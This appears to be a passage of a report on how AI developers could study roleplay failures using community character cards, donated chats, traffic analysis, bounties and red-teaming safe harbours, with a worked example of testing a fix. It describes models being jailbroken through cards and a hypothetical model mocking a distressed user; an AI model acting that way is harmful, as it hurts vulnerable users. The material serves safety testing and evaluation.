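Suppose the community cards reveal 40 kinds of failure, the machine-written ones reveal 60, and 30 kinds appear in both. The community cards then add 10 kinds that the machine-written ones missed. If the two sets revealed failures independently, the overlap would also give an estimate of the total, 40 × 60 / 30 = 80, leaving about 10 that neither set revealed. The true total would probably be higher, because some failures are easy to find and inflate the overlap.

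If the community cards added almost no new kinds of failure, the sceptics would be right about cards, at least for that model and those scenarios. Real users might still notice things that no simulated user would, such as a character who has slowly changed over a month. If the cards did add new kinds of failure, the researchers should run the machine-written set again with more attempts. A developer could have found any failure that turns up on the second run by using more computing power, without asking anyone for their characters.

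## How AI developers could learn from these communities without adding to the harm

A developer can learn from roleplayers before anyone has compared their character cards with machine-written ones. It can read what they publish, analyse its own traffic, accept donated conversations, make agreements with platforms or pay for reports. These methods provide different information and require permission from different people.

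### Public cards and forums

Reading public material takes the least effort. Forum posts show what users think has changed in a model and when they noticed it, and cards show which characters people like to play, but neither shows how often anything happens. The collection of jailbreaks by Shen and colleagues and the 16-platform study were both based on material that anyone could open.

Hobbyists published this material for each other, and few expected a company to study it. A developer should at least follow the terms of the repository that hosts it and ask writers before quoting anything that would identify them. The developer should also stay out of Discord servers that their members reasonably consider private.

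Most cards are image files, so a program that copies a whole repository could download illegal images onto a company's servers. Graphika found thousands of cards labelled as sexualised minors on a single site. A developer should exclude cards with those labels before downloading anything, collect only the text from the rest, and agree with its lawyers on what to do if illegal images still get through.

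### New cards from old themes

A developer can avoid storing community text by writing its own versions. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* to build a test of how well models roleplay. They studied characters that drew a lot of activity in large public communities and recorded only abstract features, such as the theme, the tension in a relationship, or what makes a user want to reply. From these they wrote 240 new character cards in Chinese and English, with new names, backgrounds, relationships and wording. They also added 60 characters from well-known franchises. They released none of the community text.

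The method might reduce Silas Pike, the shipwrecker from earlier sections, to a charming criminal who has to win over the person sent to catch him. A writer could then use that description to create a new character, such as a forger in Lisbon.

Whether the forger is as informative as Silas depends on why Silas caused trouble. If the model gave harmful answers because it was playing a charming criminal, the forger should bring out the same answers. If the cause was a contradiction in the card, or an instruction its author placed at the end of the prompt, the rewriting has removed it. Zhu and colleagues also screened their cards by hand for contradictory scenes and for designs that mainly tested whether a model would refuse, and they told the models to keep the content clean. These choices made sense for measuring quality, but a safety test that copied them would lose many of the most useful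 cards.

A developer could run a small test of whether rewritten cards cause the same failures as the originals. With the authors' permission, it could take 50 cards that reliably cause a failure, rewrite each one, keeping its themes but changing the wording, and run the same conversations with both versions. If 40 of the rewritten cards still cause the failure, the themes carry most of the information and the developer has little reason to keep the originals. If only 10 do, the exact wording matters and the developer needs the authors' cooperation.

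### A developer's own traffic

Companies that host their models already receive conversations from people who never post on forums. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying these conversations without having staff read them. A model first writes a brief description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The software then groups similar descriptions, summarises each group, and discards groups with too few users or conversations, with a minimum of perhaps 50 conversations. Another model then scores each summary for privacy, from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

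Analyzing conversations on a service can show how common a behavior is across the whole service, which no forum can. Users agree to this only by accepting a privacy policy, and the AI Dungeon dispute showed how angry they can get when they learn what that policy allowed.

The sampling method matters a lot for roleplay. In some analyses, Anthropic chose conversations at random. In others, it chose replies at random and took the conversations they came from, which made a conversation with forty replies about forty times as likely to be selected as one with a single reply. Sampling by reply is better for finding faults that appear late in a long story, but it would overstate how many users have long stories.

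The software can also miss rare faults. Suppose a character turns cruel in one of every 50,000 conversations. A sample of a million conversations, the size Anthropic used to study general use, would contain about 20 such cases. If the minimum group size is 50, the software would discard that group before anyone saw it. The developer could use a classifier to search for cruelty directly, but only after someone had suggested looking for it, perhaps in a forum post.

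The published analyses covered only Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, and left out its business customers. SillyTavern users connect through the API, so the analyses missed them. When Anthropic used the system in 2025 to study emotional conversations, it found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of chats, but we can infer almost nothing from that figure about people who use frontends.

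Summaries may not be anonymous either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from summaries like these. A minimum group size offers less protection if an attacker can add their own conversations to the pool. A developer should therefore limit who can see the summaries, too.

### Donated conversations

Users can also share their chats. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes the best-known collection, which roleplay enthusiasts assembled for PygmalionAI, a group that makes open roleplay models. It contains more than a million messages from 26,000 sessions with Character.AI. The average session has about 38 messages, or roughly nineteen exchanges, far more than most safety tests include. Outsiders had no other way to study long conversations with that company's model.

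PIPPA shows that hobbyists will share their chats when they trust the people asking and want the result, in this case better roleplay models. They may be less keen to help a large company that wants to restrict what its model writes. A donation tool would be more useful to researchers if it also saved the full prompt and the replies the user rejected.

Zhu and colleagues set a good standard for consent. Their five main volunteers, who wrote 5,133 messages and rated the replies, knew about the research before they started and were paid. They explicitly agreed to the release of their chats, with identifying details removed, and to the release of small models trained to imitate how each of them writes. Most terms of service don't mention releasing models like these, and a participant might agree to one release but not the other.

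People who donate their chats can't consent for the other people described in them. A donor may have based a character on an ex-girlfriend, or told a companion about a brother's drinking. Removing names doesn't help much if the story mentions the person's town, job and divorce. It is safest for donors to remove such passages on their own computers before sending anything, and for researchers to discard chats about identifiable private people. Donors should also be able to withdraw their chats later, but they can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. A developer that only needs to find faults should therefore keep the chats in-house and delete them when it has finished.

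### Agreements with platforms and routers

A character platform holds both the character card and the conversation, and a router can compare the same kind of story across many companies' models. The nearest precedent, OpenRouter's study of users who shared data for a discount, shows that a router can publish useful research without releasing any text. However, a classifier for detecting faults late in a story would need more than the start of each prompt.

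The chat data can stay on the platform. A developer could send the platform a classifier and a written definition of the fault, and the platform could run the classifier on the chats of users who had opted in and return only counts. An outside auditor might have to check the results, because a platform with bad numbers has a reason not to share them. As Character.AI's users have learned, people who opt in would also need to know what happens to their permission if someone buys the company.

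The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a bill that Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, defines a "qualified researcher" as someone who satisfies the Federal Trade Commission that their work serves the public interest and bears on risks to children, and who commits to ethical and data protection rules. An academic or non-profit affiliation is enough to show competence, but a card writer without one would have to demonstrate professional expertise in chatbots. Many of the people who know best how these models behave in character would probably struggle to do that.

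The bill would also require chatbot providers to have a procedure for conversations that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. They could use data from that procedure only to help the user concerned, not to train models or develop products. This would protect people when they are most vulnerable, but it would also stop developers from using those chats to find out why a model had responded badly. They would have to recreate the situation artificially instead.

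### Paid reports and protection for testers

A bounty pays outsiders for each fault they report. The developer gets a demonstration it can repeat, from someone who chose to take part. But existing programmes have mostly paid for ways to defeat a model's safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats those safeguards across a whole set of questions, in these cases about dangerous weapons. Neither programme would have paid for a report that a companion had become cruel. OpenAI also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a hobby that depends on sharing tips.

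Some testers care less about money than about keeping their accounts. Reproducing a fault often requires breaking the usage policy, and the company may respond by banning or suing the tester. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the usual practices for disclosing security flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for such testing (a technical safe harbour).

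Longpre and colleagues are most concerned with who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both kept that decision for themselves, and a tester can't rely on a promise to protect good-faith research if the company can reinterpret it after reading the report. An independent panel could decide instead. Even then, the promise would be a poor fit for roleplayers, because someone who finds a fault while playing for fun wasn't doing research. It should therefore also cover accidental discoveries that users report promptly.

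No company can promise protection from prosecutors, and this matters most for sexual material involving minors.

### Material that testers may not create or keep

A researcher can test whether a model will write about robbery by asking it to. The same test for sexual images of children could be illegal, because making or keeping such images is a crime in many countries, and good intentions may be no defence. Laws on written stories vary more, but both Britain and the United States have obscenity laws that can apply to text.

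Britain has begun to create an exception. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law either stopped companies from testing whether their models could produce this material or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June, let ministers write regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Ministers could authorise AI companies and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They could also set conditions, charge fees and make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

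These sections protect a tester only after Parliament has approved the regulations and ministers have then authorised that particular tester. Until then, anyone in Britain should assume that such testing is as risky as it was before. The defence can cover offences including publishing obscene material and sending indecent messages over a public network, so the regulations could eventually protect tests of written roleplay as well as image generators.

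The same Act makes it an offence to make or supply a tool designed or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence has no start date yet. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The offence covers only images, so it wouldn't apply to a text-only card.

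American testers have less legal protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports on Stanford research that recommends a federal safe harbour for this kind of red teaming. Arkansas has made an exception in its own law, but that doesn't protect testers from federal charges. In January 2026, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a federal safe harbour (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*).

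An August 2026 court decision is much too narrow to protect researchers. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld a lower court's dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated images at home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that the constitutional protection applies only if the images depict no real person and never leave the house. The lower court had let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand. The protection therefore doesn't cover a company that generates images on a server and sends them to a reviewer.

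Developers can still run some useful tests without producing anything illegal. They can test whether a model keeps track of a character's age in an innocent story, for example when a user insists that a schoolgirl has suddenly become an adult. Separately, they can test how well it enforces its rules on sexual content with adult characters. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the model would refuse sexual content involving a child, but failing either is a clear warning. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, a guide from an industry group, likewise recommends imitating real offenders' methods as closely as the law allows.

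Anyone who releases a model, such as one trained on donated roleplay, also needs legal advice. Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that people who provide a generative model, including academics, may risk criminal liability for what users make with it, although specific precautions can reduce that risk.

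### The people who read the results

Lawful material can also hurt the people who review it. Police officers, content moderators and data labellers have suffered from repeated exposure to abuse material, and cruel or suicidal roleplay may be hard to read even when no child is involved. A model should sort the conversations first, so that people read only what they need to judge. Reviewers should know what kind of material to expect, be able to decline a category without giving a reason, and have a daily limit and access to counselling. Volunteers recruited from a forum need the same protection as employees but are less likely to get it.

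### Incentives

Paying for bad behaviour could produce more of it, because if a bounty pays more for more shocking output, people will write and share cards that produce it. A developer can reduce this risk by paying a flat amount for each new kind of fault. It could pay most for faults that appear with ordinary cards, and nothing for prompts that simply tell the model to be vile. It could also pay for reports of needless refusals, which would give people who write harmless villains a reason to take part. Someone could still write a nasty card in secret and "discover" it later, but the flat payment makes that less profitable.

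A fix to a model's behavior may send users to a competitor. The developer should accept losing users who wanted exactly what it removed, but it should worry about those who leave because the fix also spoiled harmless stories, since it will lose their future reports too. The best way to avoid this is to keep the fix narrow and test it on fiction before release.

Publishing a fault can also teach people to exploit it. Security researchers usually give the company time to repair a flaw before they disclose it, and the same practice works for a hosted model. It works less well for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the faulty version forever. In either case, the developer can publish the kind of fault, how often it occurred and how it was measured, and share the wording that triggers it only with other developers who need to test their own models. The drawback is that hobbyists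 can't check a finding without the prompt, but if the fault came from the community, many of them will already know how to reproduce it.

Finally, users will stop reporting if reports lead to bans. A developer could accept reports without an account name and keep the team that receives them separate from the team that enforces the rules. But it can't promise never to act. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, will require services that host user-shared content to permanently ban adults who share child abuse material or groom children. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom plans an exception for victims and perhaps another for people who promptly report images they didn't want. A developer should therefore publish a short list of things it will always act on, and promise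 in plain language that a report about anything else won't lead to a ban for the user who sends it.

### A worked example

Suppose several users post on a forum that a model has turned cruel. They had been chatting for about forty turns with a character who was a sarcastic surgeon and an old friend in the story. When they mentioned that they were struggling in real life, the surgeon mocked them for it.

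The developer first makes sure anyone who still seems to be in distress has details of a crisis service. It then asks users for the model version, the settings, the full prompt and the number of replies they had rejected, and tells them not to send the personal parts of the chat. Three users send their prompts, none of which contains an instruction to be cruel.

Next, the developer writes a new card that keeps the character's sharp tongue and the long friendship but replaces the surgeon with Nell Garrity, a retired boxer who runs an all-night café. This protects the original card's author and the users. It also tests whether the fault occurs with that kind of character or only with one person's wording. If Nell never turns cruel, the developer should ask the author for permission to test the original card before dismissing the report.

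The conversations need a convincing simulated user, and a model that has only been told to act like one is not very convincing. Zhu and colleagues used a model to judge which of two messages a real person had written. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated message about 50% of the time. It did so 18% of the time when an ordinary model wrote the message from instructions, and 56% of the time when a model trained on that person's own chats wrote it. The developer could train such simulators on the chats of consenting adults and ask a clinician to write the messages about distress, so that no distressed person has to take part.

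Each test conversation also has to develop from the tested model's own replies, although pasting the same forty turns into every test would take less compute. Zhu and colleagues found that a borrowed history affects what a model writes next. When they improved a character's earlier lines without changing the plot, the average quality of the next reply rose by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and it fell by 0.13 when they made the lines duller. One model was far more sensitive to these changes than another, so pasted histories could change which model looks better.

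The developer runs 200 conversations with Nell's card and 200 without a card. After forty turns, the simulated user says plainly that this is not part of the story and that they are having a terrible time. The model then writes five more replies. The developer decides before starting that a conversation counts as cruel if, in any of those five replies, the model mocks the user, blames them for their distress or treats it with contempt.

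If each of the 400 conversations has 45 exchanges of the length used in the earlier lighthouse example, they need about 210 million input tokens in total, which would cost roughly $150 at the median price in OpenRouter's 2025 study. The simulated users would cost a similar amount. Reading the full transcripts takes the most work, because they would run to more than five million words. A judging model therefore reads everything, and people read only the last five replies of each flagged conversation and of a random sample of the rest. The human check is necessary because judging models can disagree. When Zhu and colleagues had two other models judge whole conversations, those models' rankings of the tested systems correlated with the main judge's at only 0.70 and 0.53.

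Suppose the results are as follows, including two further sets of conversations that the developer runs later.

| Set of 200 conversations | Cruel | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nell's card, distress after 40 turns | 30 | 15% | 10.7 to 20.6% |
| No card, distress after 40 turns | 6 | 3% | 1.4 to 6.4% |
| Nell's card, distress after 5 turns | 8 | 4% | 2.0 to 7.7% |
| Nell's card after the fix, distress after 40 turns | 4 | 2% | 0.8 to 5.0% |

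The difference between the first two rates is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With *p*₁ = 0.15, *p*₂ = 0.03 and 200 conversations in each set, the standard error is 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 12-point difference, so the card raises the rate by between 6.5 and 17.5 points, which is enough to confirm the report. The interval assumes that the conversations are independent, so if only five simulated users took part in all of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

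The third set tests whether the forty turns in the report matter. Users might have mentioned that number only because they rarely confide in a character sooner. In this example they were right that it matters, since the model is rarely cruel with the same card when the user's distress comes early. Forty turns of affectionate insults have probably become the model's main example of how to talk to this person.

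The developer trains the model on conversations in which sharp-tongued characters drop the act when the user is in real trouble, rather than making every character gentler, which would ruin Nell for everyone who enjoys her. It also includes conversations in which only the user's character is suffering and the villain stays as cruel as before, because otherwise the model may learn that any mention of sadness calls for kindness.

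Cruelty then falls from 15% to 2% in fresh conversations. The developer should repeat the test with sharp-tongued characters that were not in the training data, since the improvement may apply only to Nell. The developer also can't claim to have eliminated the fault. Even if none of the 200 conversations had turned cruel, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would affect many people on a popular service.

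Villain scenes need a separate test. Suppose the developer runs 100 scenes with characters like Silas before the fix and 100 after it, and the villain apologises or breaks character in 12 of the first set and 14 of the second. That difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the fix may have spoiled as many as 11 more villain scenes in every 100. With 1,000 scenes in each set and the same rates, the interval narrows to between about −1 and +5 points. The developer should decide before testing how much damage it would accept, then run enough scenes to rule out anything worse.

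The developer then tells the community about the fix. A good announcement names the affected model versions, describes the fault, gives the rates before and after with their intervals, and explains that villains should behave as they did before. The developer also thanks the people who reported the problem, by username if they agree, and leaves out their chats and the original card. It tells users where to report villains who have become too mild. Users will probably find some that the 1,000 scenes missed, and the developer can add those characters to the test before its next update.
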